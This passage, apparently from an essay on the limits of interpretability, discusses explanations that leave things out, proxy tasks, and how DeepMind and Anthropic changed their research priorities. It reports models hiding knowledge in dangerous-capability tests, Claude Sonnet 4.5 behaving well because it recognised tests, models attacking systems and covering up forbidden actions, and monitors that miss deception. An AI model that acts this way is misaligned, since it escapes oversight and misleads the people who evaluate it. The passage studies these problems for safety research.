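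Even a faithful explanation of a model may not explain what the model predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who train a model to predict something in nature, explain the model, and treat the explanation as a discovery about nature. Suppose a network accurately predicts heart disease from photographs of the eye, and a perfectly faithful explanation shows that it relies on the width of the blood vessels. We still wouldn't know how the disease works, because the width of the vessels might simply indicate the patient's age. Oh and Jin argue that scientists need outside support, such as an established theory or the possibility of an experiment, to turn the explanation into even a serious hypothesis about the disease.

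Oh and Jin discuss faithful explanations, but their argument also suggests a use for unfaithful ones, which can be a good source of hypotheses as long as people test them. If the explanation had named the vessels by mistake, cardiologists could still test the idea and might find it was right.

### One explanation, three purposes

Interpretability researchers may use the same explanation to predict what a network will do, to change it, or to argue that it will never do something dangerous. We can consider each use with an explanation from *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions with two possible answers, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first mentioned a harmful plan for the answer. Goel and colleagues found that harm-detection features interact with a refusal feature,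 which reduces the network's attention to the right answer. Suppressing that one feature raised accuracy to 93%.

Suppose, for illustration, that this explanation leaves out a second feature that has the same effect but responds only to one rare phrase. In a million requests, users openly state a harmful plan 10,000 times and use the rare phrase once. The model withholds the right answer in all 10,001 cases.

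The explanation correctly predicts whether the model will withhold the answer in 999,999 of the million cases. For someone who wants to predict typical behaviour, including the second feature would complicate the explanation and make almost no difference to its accuracy.

An engineer who edits the model's behaviour by suppressing the first feature prevents 10,000 of the 10,001 failures, which is a success by most standards. The engineer should worry more about what else the feature does than about the one remaining failure. A refusal feature presumably also helps the model turn down dangerous requests. An explanation of the wrong answers could leave this out without harm, but the engineer needs to know it before suppressing the feature.

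**Ruling out a dangerous behaviour.** A developer now wants to conclude that the edited model can't withhold what it knows. This could matter greatly in a test for dangerous knowledge, because a model that hid its knowledge would appear safer than it was. The conclusion covers every possible input, so a single exception makes it false. Anyone who discovers the phrase can also use it as often as they like, even if it is rare in ordinary requests.

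Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the omission. A sample of 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million phrase. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs enough requests n that

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which is about three million. Even this works only if the test requests resemble those the model will receive later.

After Goel and colleagues suppressed the refusal feature, the model still got about nine of the 129 questions wrong, an accuracy of 93%. That is good evidence that the feature matters, and it may be good enough for editing the model. But the errors would refute a claim that suppressing the feature always restores the right answer. They might come from another mechanism or from suppressing the feature by the wrong amount.

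Average scores can make large omissions look small. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) points out that a sparse autoencoder might capture only half of a network's features, or even a tenth, and still raise its prediction loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Bushnaq also estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A small rise in loss might reassure someone who wants rough predictions, but someone who needs to know that no dangerous feature is missing should not rely on it.

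### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that this goal still seemed far out of reach and that the field's practical successes had come from very incomplete understanding. They could not rule out that the ambitious approach would eventually work, and did not think everyone should abandon it. But they expected to do more good by choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring their progress on *proxy tasks*, tests with objective results that stand in for the real goal.

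They also thought researchers could easily fool themselves without such tests, and gave their own work as an example. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to reduce the reconstruction error for a given level of sparsity. They succeeded, but could not say what a smaller error meant or how small it needed to be. They learned more from testing their prediction that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar inputs. For the most part, these classifiers did no better.

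Nanda, who leads the team, was blunter in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying he didn't see a realistic way to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. But he thought interpretability had already been useful for safety and could achieve more if researchers accepted this limit.

Anthropic described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that its team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and working out how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models do at different levels of detail.

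Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency. Investigators often check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. To find out why, investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour.

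### Does success on a task show that a simplification is harmless?

On Strevens's rule, a distortion is acceptable if it makes no difference to what we want to explain or achieve. If a method reliably does a task on new cases, its distortions can't matter much for that task. This is a good argument for accepting them there, even if researchers don't know what they are. Practical tasks can also expose a problem that nobody suspected, as when the autoencoder classifiers failed to cope better with unfamiliar inputs. Nanda and colleagues had seen no sign of this problem in the reconstruction errors.

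But success may have another cause. *Steering* a model means adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. Eftekharizadeh's test with scrambled labels showed that this can have an effect even if the direction doesn't represent what the researchers think. Choosing the most successful of many methods also creates a bias, since a few useless ones may pass by luck, as parts of the dead salmon's brain did.

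*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), a forum essay, makes a related objection to Nanda and colleagues' approach. Interpretability methods have to compete on the same tasks with methods that need fewer resources and don't use the model's internals. The essay argues that research survives this competition by scoring well, whether or not it helps people understand the model. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post worried about the effect on science more generally, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be used.

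Nanda and colleagues' main example supports both sides. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction that represented this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. This simple technique solved a practical problem without a complete account of the network.

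However, Anthropic's original tests were also a kind of proxy task, and the model had a perfect score on them. The tests stood in for ordinary use, on the assumption that the model would behave the same way when it knew it was being tested. Researchers could not have told from the score alone that this assumption was false. A proxy task simplifies the real goal, so it can contain an unknown idealization of its own. The corrected figure is also uncertain because, according to Nanda and colleagues, the steering only partly solved the problem, so the model may still have had some awareness of being tested.

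Success on a task can therefore justify relying on a method for similar predictions and edits, but it can't show that a behaviour will never occur. Nanda accepts this limit. A method with gaps may still be valuable for monitoring. If a monitor catches 60% of a model's attempts to deceive its users, investigators can examine those cases and confirm them with other evidence, but they can't infer from a day without alarms that the model made no attempts.

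The decision to give up on complete understanding also depends on how hard that understanding is to achieve. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers have been too pessimistic. Many turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, like cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes most of this to weak tools and flaws in the design of early networks. In an image network with ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the early network. Cammarata also reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

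If Cammarata is right, researchers could study networks directly and avoid the distortions that come from training a second model to describe them. They would still have to explain how the neurons work together, and a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour would also have to account for the unexplained neurons.
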